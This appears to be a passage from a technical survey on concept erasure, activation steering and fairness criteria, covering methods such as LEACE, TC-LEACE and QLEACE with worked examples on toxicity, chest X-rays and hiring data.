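At a strength of 1, where the steering vector can be interpreted as a transport map, using clusters made no clear difference. Clusters helped only with stronger steering, which itself reduces fluency. At a strength of 3, the single vector removed 85 per cent of Gemma's toxicity and 76 per cent of Granite's, but raised perplexity by about a third. The selective map reduced fluency even more at that strength. But when the single vector was strengthened until its toxicity was as low as the selective map's, the selective map had 7 per cent lower perplexity on Gemma and 12.5 per cent lower on Granite. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the reduction in toxicity on Granite, but only one did on Gemma, and only at a strength of 3.

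Too much smoothing in the transport plan ruined the selective map. With the amount used in the CHaRS code, the models produced repeated fragments at a strength of 3. A toxicity classifier gives such text a good score because it contains nothing offensive. Perplexity didn't reveal the problem either. On Gemma, it fell from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths 2 and 3 while the text got worse, because loops of short words are easy to predict.

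It is also unclear whether the selective map's advantage comes from having many vectors. As a control, the study used the same clusters and plan but gave nearly every token the same push, which was somewhat longer than the ordinary steering vector and pointed in a slightly different direction. At strengths of 2 and 3, the control left 14 to 30 per cent less toxicity than the ordinary vector. The selective map did better than the control on Granite, but not significantly better on Gemma. Steering with one vector equal to the selective map's average push would help separate the benefit of treating tokens differently from the benefit of a better single direction, but the study did not try this.

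## When the unwanted attribute is correlated with the task

Repair and steering both compare whole groups, such as all women with all men or all toxic text with all civil text. But the groups may differ in something the task depends on. Making the groups alike then removes some of the information a classifier needs. It can also make the unwanted attribute easier to detect among cases that are otherwise equal.

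### Equal acceptance rates or equal error rates

In symbols, parity, also called *statistical parity*, means that

P(accepted | S = 1) = P(accepted | S = 0)

*Equalised odds* makes the same demand separately for each value of the true outcome Y:

P(accepted | Y = y, S = 1) = P(accepted | Y = y, S = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1

The groups must therefore have equal true and false positive rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the conflict with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. In the example, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with only 200 of 2,000 young workers. The table compares three classifiers.

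| Classifier | Group | Accepted | Accepted among those who repay | Accepted among those who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experienced | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| | Young | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | Experienced | 43% | 70% | 30% |
| | Young | 34% | 70% | 30% |
| C | Experienced | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| | Young | 30% | 70% | 26% |

Classifier A meets both criteria, but it is no better than a lottery. B has equalised odds, but the ratio of its acceptance rates is 0.78, so it fails the 80 per cent rule. C has parity, but among people who won't repay, it accepts young people about two and a half times as often as experienced ones.

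If p is the share of a group that repays, the group's acceptance rate is p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate). Under equalised odds, the two groups' acceptance rates therefore differ by

(p₀ − p₁) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This is zero only if the groups repay equally often or the classifier is useless. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that requiring only one of the two error rates to match removes the conflict. Classifier C meets this weaker requirement because its true positive rates are equal.

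The conflict also depends on the outcome having only two values. Suppose a firm accepts 20 per cent of weak applicants, 50 per cent of average applicants and 80 per cent of strong applicants, regardless of group. If one group is entirely average and the other is half weak and half strong, the firm accepts 50 per cent of each group, and both criteria hold.

Full repair imposes parity on every classifier that later uses the data. If the outcome is yes-or-no and its true rate differs between groups, no useful classifier can satisfy both parity and equalised odds. Whether this is a fault depends on how far the recorded outcome can be trusted. Loan repayment is a fairly objective fact, but past hiring decisions may reflect discrimination, and a classifier that satisfied equalised odds on those records would then carry it forward.

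### The same conflict inside activations

He and colleagues prove a version of this result for activations. Their main example is detecting a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The unwanted attribute S is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two often occur together.

Suppose for illustration that 80 per cent of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 20 per cent of those without. Take any linear score of the activations that reveals nothing about the tube once the diagnosis is known. It averages g₁ for collapsed lungs and g₀ for other images, with or without a tube. The overall averages are then

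with a tube: g₀ + 0.8 (g₁ − g₀)

without a tube: g₀ + 0.2 (g₁ − g₀)

The gap is 0.6 (g₁ − g₀), or in general β (g₁ − g₀), where β is the difference between the two rates and g₁ − g₀ is the task signal. Linear guardedness requires this gap to be zero for every linear score. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score carries no signal about the diagnosis. An edit therefore cannot achieve linear guardedness both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear task signal. The algebra is the same as in the mortgage example, with average scores in place of acceptance rates.

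Making the activations fully independent of S overall does not solve the problem, because no useful score can then be independent of S within each diagnosis. This follows from applying the same argument to every function of a score.

A useful score therefore has to cancel the gap. If it separates the diagnoses equally well in both groups, then for the same diagnosis, images with a tube must score lower than images without one by 0.6 times the task signal. If the signal is 10 points, images without a tube could average 0 for healthy lungs and 10 for collapsed ones, while images with a tube average −6 and 4. Both groups now average 2 overall, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to guess whether there is a tube.

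The diagnosis also gets worse. A collapsed lung with a tube now scores only 4 points above a healthy lung without one, instead of 10. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the groups are equally large, and the original score ranked a random collapsed lung above a random healthy one 90 per cent of the time. That figure drops to 77 per cent overall, and to 70 per cent when a collapsed lung with a tube is compared with a healthy lung without one, as happens in 64 per cent of comparisons.

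Repaired test scores can reveal an applicant's sex in the same way. In Feldman and colleagues' admissions example, a woman and a man both score 500, and the repair changes her score to 437.5 and his to 625. If the original test measured ability equally well in both sexes, the repaired scores reveal the sex of equally able applicants.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

Someone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can guess, without seeing any activations, that the patient probably has a tube. He et al. call this *imputation*. *Conditional leakage* is the information about S that the activations still carry among cases with the same task label. An edit cannot prevent imputation unless it also hides the diagnosis, but it could in principle remove conditional leakage and leave the task intact.

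They measure both with the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random case with the attribute above a random case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Guessing from the task label alone scores 1/2 + |β|/2, which is 0.8 in the example with rates of 80 and 20 per cent. An attacker who scores above this *imputation ceiling* must be exploiting conditional leakage, but one who scores below it may be doing so too.

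LEACE removes the direction in which activations vary with S overall. That direction mixes the effect of the tube itself with the effect of the diagnosis that tends to accompany it. He and colleagues' alternative, *task-conditional LEACE* or TC-LEACE, separates them:

1. Measure how activations vary with S among cases with task label 0, and again among cases with task label 1.
2. Whiten the activations, remove both of these directions, and undo the whitening.

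The hospital needs tube and diagnosis labels to fit the edit, but then applies the same function to every image without knowing its diagnosis. After the edit, images with and without a tube have equal means within each diagnosis on the data used for fitting. Their overall means still differ because TC-LEACE is designed to keep the association explained by the diagnosis.

Keeping that association makes sense only if the task label is legitimate. If a firm used TC-LEACE with biased hiring decisions as the task label, the edit could preserve the pattern the firm wanted to remove.

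### Results on chest X-rays

He and colleagues used 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without one, so β is 0.77 and the imputation ceiling is 0.886. The activations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The table gives AUROCs on new patients. The best attacker is either a linear classifier or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

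| What a classifier tries to detect | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from activations alone, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

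TC-LEACE reduced the linear classifier's accuracy by about a quarter as much as LEACE did, with about the same conditional leakage. In exchange for the larger loss, LEACE only prevented guesses about the tube that could be made from the diagnosis anyway. The neural network lost little accuracy under either edit, because LEACE hides the association between tube and diagnosis only from linear classifiers.

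As the theory predicts, the losses were larger for collapsed lungs with a tube than for those without one. Without an edit, the linear classifier's AUROC for telling collapsed lungs with a tube from images with neither condition was 0.949. It fell to 0.614 after LEACE and to 0.887 after TC-LEACE. For collapsed lungs without a tube, AUROC was 0.886 without an edit, 0.808 after LEACE and 0.854 after TC-LEACE. Some of the original accuracy on images with a tube probably came from detecting the tube instead of the collapsed lung, as classifiers are known to do. But TC-LEACE also beat LEACE on images without a tube, so its advantage doesn't come only from preserving that shortcut.

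Neither edit stopped the neural network attacker, and even the linear attacker did better than chance after TC-LEACE. One reason is that only about 100 patients in the data used for each fit had a tube but no collapsed lung, so the estimated direction was imprecise. When He and colleagues fitted the edits on the same activations they released, a linear attacker's AUROC within each of the two diagnoses was 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE, and 0.50 and 0.48 after TC-LEACE. Estimation error therefore does not explain all the information that remained after LEACE.

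A third method made privacy worse. It subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, which requires knowing each patient's tube status. The neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 without any edit to 0.944 with this one. Part of the average difference is due to the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it creates the kind of shift in the example with scores of −6 and 4. Fairness repair that moves each group's mean to a common point creates the same kind of shift.

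### How an ordinary probe test can pass

A hospital might check its edit by training a linear probe to detect tubes. If it trains and tests the probe on the data used to fit LEACE, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. LEACE guarantees that result, so the check provides no evidence about leakage among patients with the same diagnosis.

The hospital might also compare an attacker with the imputation ceiling, but this comparison can miss information that the activations reveal beyond the diagnosis. After LEACE, the best attacker using activations alone reached 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker who also knew the diagnosis reached 0.771.

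The example scores show how both results can be true. A score of 4 is hard to interpret without the diagnosis, because it lies between the averages for healthy and collapsed lungs without a tube. For a patient known to have a collapsed lung, it clearly indicates a tube. This is mostly hidden in an overall AUROC when the association is strong, because pairs of patients with the same diagnosis make up at most 1 − |β| of all the pairs compared, or 23 per cent here. TC-LEACE would also appear leakier than LEACE on the overall test, although the two leak about equally within each diagnosis.

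Even a perfect probe for S can miss information that the activation carries only in combination with the task label. If S and the task label are independent coin tosses, and the edited activation records only whether they match, then the activation alone contains no information about S, but the activation and the task label together determine S completely. A useful audit has to test for S separately within each task label, with nonlinear probes as well as linear ones.

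### When the correlation is weak

The X-rays are one case with an unusually strong association. For a broader test, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. They chose 85 pairs of attributes with |β| from 0 to 0.68, treated one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as unwanted, and tested the pairs on four image networks.

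After LEACE, the best attackers could still detect the unwanted attribute among images with the same task label, with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 depending on the network. LEACE left at least 91 per cent of the original conditional leakage, measured as the AUROC's margin above 0.5. Most of the remaining leakage seems to come from the familiar weakness of linear erasure against nonlinear probes, rather than from the conflict with the task. For CLIP, one of the four networks, a linear attacker given the task label reached an average AUROC of only 0.58, and 0.62 among the one-third of pairs with the strongest association.

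Linear classifiers also lost little accuracy because of the conflict, between 0.011 and 0.014 on average and between 0.031 and 0.039 in the most strongly associated third of pairs. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss in that third and made almost no difference elsewhere. In the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Its advantage over all 85 pairs did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance. The method looks worth using when the association is strong. Users can check whether it is worth using beforehand with a formula based on the unedited activations, which predicted the loss from the conflict to within about 0.003 on average.

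### What any eraser has to give up

Another response is to protect the task directly. SPLINCE, introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), achieves linear guardedness and exactly preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. This is possible unless the task and the concept vary along the same direction. Like LEACE, SPLINCE flattens activations along one line, but it places the flattened activations differently.

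The theorem also applies to SPLINCE. SPLINCE keeps the linear task signal and equalises the overall means, so whenever β is not zero it must leave S linearly detectable within at least one task label. A newly trained linear classifier without regularisation makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that results for retrained linear classifiers differed between the two methods by at most 0.009. This equivalence holds only for retrained classifiers, so SPLINCE could still have an advantage inside a network whose later layers keep their old weights.

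Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much information can survive if the edited activation is fully independent of S. Their limit is

information kept about X ≤ H(X | S)

where X is the original activation and H(X | S) is its conditional entropy, the uncertainty about X that remains once S is known, measured in bits. An edited activation that carries no information about S can only help to distinguish cases within a group, and it can't resolve more uncertainty than exists there.

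For example, suppose X takes four equally likely values, two found only among women and two only among men. X contains 2 bits of information, of which 1 is the person's sex. An eraser can map the first value in each group to one point and the second value to another. The result contains no information about sex and keeps 1 bit, the most that any such eraser can keep.

Reaching the limit this way requires two conditions. First, the groups must have the same probabilities up to a relabelling of the values. If one group splits 50–50 between its two values and the other 90–10, no one-to-one matching works, and some further information is lost. Second, the groups must have *disjoint supports*, meaning that no activation value occurs in more than one group. Otherwise the activation alone doesn't determine which group's matching the eraser should use.

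The second condition is doubtful for real networks. Saillenfest (2026) extends the approach to continuous activations in *MUtE* and argues that groups inevitably overlap in practice. The method therefore uses a classifier to predict each case's group, and wrong predictions prevent a perfect match. When groups overlap, an edit may keep far less information than the limit allows. If X is a single yes-or-no value that agrees with S 90 per cent of the time in both groups, the limit is about 0.47 bits. But any edit of X that is independent of S must also be independent of X, so it keeps no information about X.

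These limits concern information in general, and an activation could keep much of it while losing what the task needs. Task accuracy has a simpler limit. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large second group are truly positive, a classifier with parity still accepts the same share q of both. It must be wrong about at least |q − 0.8| of the first group and |q − 0.2| of the second. These add up to at least 0.6, so its average error is at least 30 per cent. Every classifier trained on activations that are fully independent of S faces this limit. The neural network in the X-ray experiment stayed accurate after LEACE because LEACE does not make the activations independent of S.

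Simai and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the content worth keeping is independent of S. When they simulated a weak correlation, the loss was also small, so the conflict matters little until the correlation is substantial.

### Which condition an edit to behaviour should satisfy

Dangerous and legitimate uses often draw on the same knowledge. Suppose a developer collects dangerous and harmless requests to a language model, and 80 per cent of the dangerous ones concern virology, against 20 per cent of the harmless ones. If danger shifts the activations by the same amount v on every topic, and virology shifts them by t, the difference between the two means is

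v + 0.6 t

A steering vector computed from these requests would therefore push the model away from virology as well as from danger, which would noticeably affect vaccine researchers. He and colleagues worked with images and newly trained classifiers, so applying their result to a model's behaviour is an inference, but the vector's mixing of topic and danger follows from arithmetic alone. A simple remedy is to compare dangerous and harmless requests on the same topic, which gives v alone.

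The choice between overall and within-topic guardedness is harder because it depends on what the developer wants. If the model should refuse dangerous requests and answer the rest, neither condition is suitable. To distinguish a dangerous virology question from a harmless one, the model must use the kind of information that counts as conditional leakage in a hospital. If that information were erased, the model could only refuse all virology questions or answer all of them.

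If the model should not have the knowledge at all, the edit has to remove it, and legitimate users lose it too. TC-LEACE with virology as the task would be the wrong tool for this, because it is designed to preserve the task signal.

Guardedness within each task label suits attributes that should make no difference once the task is fixed, such as race among equally qualified applicants. Karvonen and Marks avoided the conflict in their hiring tests because their résumés differed only in cues to race or gender, so qualifications were uncorrelated with either. In a real pool of applicants, they may be correlated, and an edit that equalises the overall means could then create a gap between the scores of equally qualified people.

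Someone also has to choose which label to compare cases within, and a bad choice can hide the problem. An employer who requires an unnecessary degree can look fair when applicants with the same education are compared, while excluding most of one group. With a language model, the obvious label for separating legitimate from dangerous virology is the user's stated purpose, which an attacker can make up.

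## Maps that need to know who belongs to which group

Many repairs apply a different rule to each group, which is another reason they need a group label for every new case. In Feldman and colleagues' admissions example, a school that doesn't know the sex of an applicant who scored 500 can't tell whether the repaired score should be 437.5 or 625.

Repairing only the training data does not solve this. Suppose a classifier trained on the repaired scores learns a pass mark of 550, which 16 per cent of each sex reach. If the school then gives it new applicants' unrepaired scores, 50 per cent of the women and about 0.1 per cent of the men pass.

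Feldman and colleagues' repair is a *group-aware map*, which needs to know each case's group. A *group-blind map* applies the same function to every case. LEACE and the midpoint edit from Karvonen and Marks are group-blind, so engineers need group labels to fit them but not to apply them. Both equalise only the groups' means. Making whole distributions identical without knowing anyone's group is much harder.

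### What one map for everyone can achieve

Zhou and Mareček attempt this in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*. Their map splits each case into weighted copies with different repaired values. To see what such a map can do, suppose equal numbers of women and men take a test with three possible results.

| Score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% |
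| Middle | 40% | 40% |
| High | 40% | 20% |

A low score suggests a man as strongly as a high score suggests a woman. To hide sex completely, the map has to mix low and high scorers evenly at every repaired value. The repaired scores can still show who scored in the middle, but they can't distinguish the best applicants from the worst. A group-aware repair would have kept the applicants of each sex in order of score.

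In general, the map must satisfy this condition for every repaired value j:

Σ γ_ij V_i = 0, where V_i = (P(i | women) − P(i | men)) / P(i)

Here γ_ij is the share of all cases that move from value i to value j, and the sum runs over the original values. In the example, V is −2/3 for low scores, 0 for middle scores and 2/3 for high ones. Zhou and Mareček prove that a map meeting the condition always exists, but the map in their proof gives everyone a random draw from the target distribution, whatever their original score. Their algorithm looks for a map that moves the data less. How much information it can preserve depends on the data; for instance, a second test unrelated to sex could stay unchanged.

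Computing V requires each group's distribution but not any individual's group. An organisation could take the distributions from a census, provided its own data are an unbiased sample of the same population. That is a strong assumption, since people who apply for a job or a loan are rarely a random sample. Zhou and Mareček didn't test this assumption in their experiments, because they had no population figures and computed V from the labelled data they were repairing.

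### Hiding the attribute at decision time

Another group-blind approach changes the classifier instead of the data. The training algorithm uses the protected attribute to bring the groups' acceptance rates closer together, but the finished classifier does not take it as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods *disparate learning processes* and argue that they still treat the groups differently, only less openly.

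If the other features x determine sex exactly, so that sex = g(x), then any rule f(x, sex) can be written as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking sex as an input. If the features reveal sex only partly, the classifier has to favour people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past employers hired only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. A disparate learning process nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

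Their second example uses about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Real admission rates hardly differed by gender, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59. Compared with an ordinary classifier, the disparate learning process turned 43 admissions into rejections. Although the method was meant to help women, 5 of those 43 students were women whose other features resembled men's.

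A firm can instead set a separate pass mark for each group. Once it has decided what share of each group to accept, it makes the most correct decisions by accepting the members of each group who are most likely to be qualified. A group-blind rule that accepts the same shares can match this accuracy but not exceed it. In the admissions data, the disparate learning process raised the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates from 0.71 to 0.78 and could not raise it further. Separate pass marks brought the ratio to about 1, with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

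Separate pass marks also did better than the disparate learning process on four of five public data sets, at the same accuracy. For predicting high incomes, the ratio was 0.53 with separate pass marks and 0.29 with the disparate learning process. Lipton and colleagues tested only one such process, which relies on approximations, so that method may account for some of the difference.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that this reordering is unavoidable for any group-blind rule that achieves parity in predictions such as salaries, if the best unrestricted predictions lack parity and no one's features reveal their group with certainty. Suppose such a rule kept everyone in order within each group. Because any set of features could belong to either group, the rule would have to keep the whole population in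 order. The original predictions would then be a function of the new ones, so they would have parity too, which contradicts the assumption that they lack it.

They also characterise the most accurate group-blind prediction with parity. It depends on only two quantities: the best unrestricted prediction and

Δ(x) ∝ P(group 1 | x) / p₁ − P(group 2 | x) / p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. Δ measures how strongly someone's features point to one group or the other. The best group-blind rule therefore does what Lipton and colleagues suspected, and bases its predictions on an estimate of group membership.

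The main reply is a practical one from Divol and Gaucher, who still consider group-blind rules important because the law may forbid using the attribute or the organisation may not have it. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds the objection that these methods ignore what caused a disparity and could make the underlying injustice worse. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that ignoring the attribute can leave both groups and a lender worse off when a feature means different things in different groups. Having children, for example, goes with longer working hours for men and shorter ones for women. Suppose fathers repaid loans and childless men didn't, while the reverse held for women, and all four groups were the same size. A bank that didn't know applicants' sex would then give each of them even odds of repaying, and might lend to nobody.

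### When a detector guesses the group

An organisation that doesn't know which group each person belongs to could guess and then apply a group-aware repair. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that this generally fails to achieve parity. The admissions example suggests one reason. An average woman, with 550, receives 700 if the school mistakes her for a man, and an average man, with 400, receives 362.5 if it mistakes him for a woman. If the school guesses wrong for 10 per cent of each sex, regardless of score, the repaired averages are 497.5 for women and about 464 for men, instead of 475 for both.

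Generali Lince and colleagues use the probability that someone belongs to each group instead of assigning them to a single group. Their theory also covers unreliable group labels. As the label becomes more accurate, the best prediction changes from the group-blind one to the group-aware one.

Steering a neural network raises the same problem, because new activations come without group labels. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network that predicted gender with 96.8 per cent accuracy. For toxicity, they edited only the activations they identified as toxic. Choosing those that lay nearer to the toxic mean worked better than using the trained classifiers they tried.

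The effect of a detector's mistakes on the means is easy to calculate when the edit is a steering vector, which moves every flagged case by the full difference between the means:

share of the difference that remains = share of toxic cases missed + share of civil cases wrongly flagged

The share of the difference between the group means that remains after the edit is twice the detector's balanced error rate. If the gender detector was wrong about 3.2 per cent of each gender, 6.4 per cent of the difference remained. That is enough to break linear guardedness, but it seems to have mattered little in practice, since matching the means reduced bias about as much as LEACE did.

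The outcome for a misclassified activation depends on why the detector was wrong. In the earlier one-dimensional example, toxic activations centre on 4 and civil ones on 0. The nearer-mean rule flags everything above 2, so it misses 16 per cent of toxic activations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civil ones. The missed activations average about 0.95, so later layers that respond only to this direction would already treat most of them as fairly civil. They could still lead to abusive text if toxicity also appears in other directions.

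The wrongly flagged activations don't move to very unusual values either. A civil activation at 2.5 moves to −1.5, which is within the normal civil range. A detector that relied on other evidence might flag a civil activation at 0, which would then move to −4, a value that later layers rarely received in training. This difference may be why the simple rule worked better than trained classifiers.

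Engineers can also edit everything without using a detector. Singh and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, measuring toxicity as before and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Edit | Activations edited | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.39 | 22.6 |
| Means | Flagged | 0.33 | 22.7 |
| Means | All | 0.28 | 23.7 |
| Means and covariances | Flagged | 0.29 | 24.2 |
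| Means and covariances | All | 0.17 | 54.0 |

Matching covariances on every activation reduced toxicity most but more than doubled perplexity, probably because it reshapes civil activations with a matrix fitted to toxic ones. Shifting every activation by the same vector was far less harmful and reduced toxicity about as much as the covariance edit did when used with a detector. Like AcT, the uniform shift changes how later layers respond without hiding toxicity.

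### A correct label can leave a new trace

*Oracle LEACE*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, describes a version of that eraser that uses group labels. When two groups are the same size, it moves each group's activations by half the difference between the group means. Knowing the labels allows a smaller edit than LEACE makes, but the post warns that even with perfect labels, the edit can make the concept easier for a nonlinear network to detect.

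A group-aware map takes the group label as an input along with the activation, so its output can contain more information about the label than the activation did. The data processing inequality rules this out for a group-blind map like LEACE, whose output depends only on the activation.

For example, suppose a data set contains equal numbers of ships and frogs, and one pixel has an average brightness of 120 in the ships and 100 in the frogs, on a scale from 0 to 255. To equalise the averages, the edit subtracts 10 from the ships and adds 10 to the frogs. Where that pixel was black, its value was 0 in both classes, but after the edit it is −10 in a ship and 10 in a frog, so it identifies the class perfectly.

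Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, found that networks can learn to exploit such traces. They asked whether image classifiers still learn when the simplest differences between classes are gone. Their eraser, QLEACE (quadratic LEACE), gives every class the same mean and covariance. It applies a separate matrix and shift to each class, using the transport formula for Gaussians to move the class towards the barycentre that the classes would have if they were Gaussian. They prove that no quadratic classifier can then do better than a constant guess under any convex loss. In the earlier example of two bell curves with equal means and different variances, QLEACE would stop the probe that squares the number from telling the curves apart.

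But QLEACE leaves other differences. The possible images fill a box with one dimension per pixel value, each running from 0 to 255. Each class's map stretches and tilts the box differently, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes. Feldman and colleagues' repair leaves no such differences in a single continuous feature, because it matches the whole distribution, not just the mean and variance.

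Quirke and Belrose trained several kinds of network on edited images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Two modern designs, Swin V2 and ConvNeXt V2, at first learned more slowly on images edited with QLEACE than on images edited any other way. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images, which the researchers call *backfiring*.

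The table comes from a version of the experiment in which they first rescaled every pixel value to the same mean and variance. Each figure is the area under the curve of loss against the number of training images, so a higher figure means the classes were harder to learn. The last column shows ALF-QLEACE, the label-free version, which applies the same map to every image.

| Network | No edit | LEACE | QLEACE | Label-free version |
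|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 |
| LeNet, an early image network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 |

QLEACE backfired on ConvNeXt, making the classes far easier to learn. It also backfired on Swin, but the figure for Swin doesn't show this because a long period of high loss early in training outweighs the low loss at the end.

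On CIFAR-10, QLEACE consistently slowed down plain feedforward networks and did not backfire. On CIFARNet, another image set, it backfired even on networks with two or three layers, so using a simple network does not reliably prevent backfiring.

A third method adjusted the images directly until the classes had nearly equal means and covariances. It also used the labels but did not backfire. It kept every pixel value between 0 and 255, which fits the explanation that networks recognise the distorted boxes. Quirke and Belrose conclude that all their quadratic methods backfired, but their results show this only for QLEACE.

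The label-free version first applies LEACE, then removes the directions in which some class's covariance differs most from the average. It can't add information about the class, but it leaves some quadratic differences. In most of the main experiments, it made the images easier to learn than LEACE alone did. The researchers suspect that removing high-variance directions helps training in general, but a test of this was inconclusive.

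All these networks trained on edited data from the start. The closest parallel is a hospital that uses each patient's true label to edit representations before sharing them, because the recipients will train new classifiers that could find the trace left by the edit. The group-aware edit of chest X-rays by He and colleagues also backfired, although in that case the correlation with the diagnosis was enough to explain the result.

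EleutherAI suspects that group-aware erasure is most useful for editing a model after training, because the model's layers are then fixed and can't learn the trace that the erasure leaves. EleutherAI reports no experiment that tests this. Fine-tuning the model with the edit in place would let the layers learn that trace.

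## Whether removing a concept changes what the model does

An edit to a model's activations is usually meant to change what the model does. Layers with fixed weights cannot learn to use the traces the edit leaves behind, but it still fails if the behaviour continues after the concept is gone from an activation. The behaviour can also stop while the concept is still easy to detect.

### Readable, used and expressed

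A concept is *readable* if a probe can recover it from an activation. The model *uses* the concept if changing only the concept in that activation would change the output. The concept is *expressed* if the output varies with it on the inputs people care about.

Suppose a hiring model has a layer that holds two numbers for each applicant. One is skill, q, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other is sex, s, which is 1 for women and −1 for men. The model accepts everyone whose score, q + ks, is above a cut-off. If k is 0, a probe can read sex perfectly from the layer, but the model doesn't use it, so erasing s changes no decision.

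If k is 0.1, the model uses sex, and equally skilled women score 0.2 points higher than men. With a cut-off that accepts 95 per cent of applicants, men's and women's acceptance rates differ by 2 percentage points, compared with 8 when the cut-off accepts half. An auditor who tests the model only on vacancies for which it accepts most applicants could conclude that it ignores sex.

An engineer might set s, the component that encodes sex, to zero at the last word of the résumé, so that no probe can read sex there. The next layer's attention can then copy that information back from the applicant's name, making the decision depend on sex again. Or the model might not use sex at all but favor applicants with unbroken employment, which is less common among women. The gap in acceptance rates between men and women would then remain.

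If the activations of all tokens at some layer are jointly independent of sex, then by the data processing inequality, everything the later layers compute from them is also independent of sex. Linear guardedness does not guarantee this, and neither does an edit at a single token.

### Bias in embeddings and bias in applications

Fairness researchers ran into this problem with word embeddings. Many measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for instance, whether career words lie closer to male words and family words closer to female ones. They hoped that reducing this bias would make applications built on the embeddings fairer.

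Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias measured in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems that use them. They made some embeddings more biased and others less, by changing either the training text or the finished word vectors. They then used each set of embeddings to train a system that detects hate speech or one that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and compared the system's error rates across groups. They did this with two embedding methods and tested hate speech detection in both English and Spanish.

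No correlation held across all conditions. WEAT correlated moderately with bias in the pronoun system with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText embeddings, and in some other conditions the relationship was negative. The researchers deliberately chose methods that change which words cluster together, so the cosmetic debiasing that Gonen and Goldberg criticised doesn't explain the result.

The embedding test and the application test may disagree partly because they mostly measured different biases, as Katô and Miyao (2024) point out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. When Katô and Miyao took the words for the embedding test from the application's test data, they found moderate to high correlations with some application measures and almost none with others.

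In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied the language model RoBERTa. In one task, they *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, to recognise people's occupations from online biographies. The fine-tuned model recognised surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she", however strongly the researchers had debiased RoBERTa beforehand. Even a model trained from random weights had a similar pattern of gender gaps across occupations.

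The fine-tuning data explained the gaps better. A 10 per cent increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5 per cent increase in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. Yet balancing the pronouns within each occupation hardly changed the gaps either. Steed and colleagues suggest that rebalancing leaves the context of the words unchanged.

These results are weak evidence about editing a finished model, because both studies trained a classifier after the debiasing, and it could relearn the bias. Prompting is a closer comparison because it leaves the weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models' gender bias across 40 occupations with and without a task prompt, and found correlations of at least 0.94. A high correlation means only that the same occupations stay the most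 biased, and the average bias can still change. In Llama 3 70B, it fell from 22 to 10 per cent with a plain prompt. Both measurements also came from the model's answers to the same sentences, so they provide little information about its activations.

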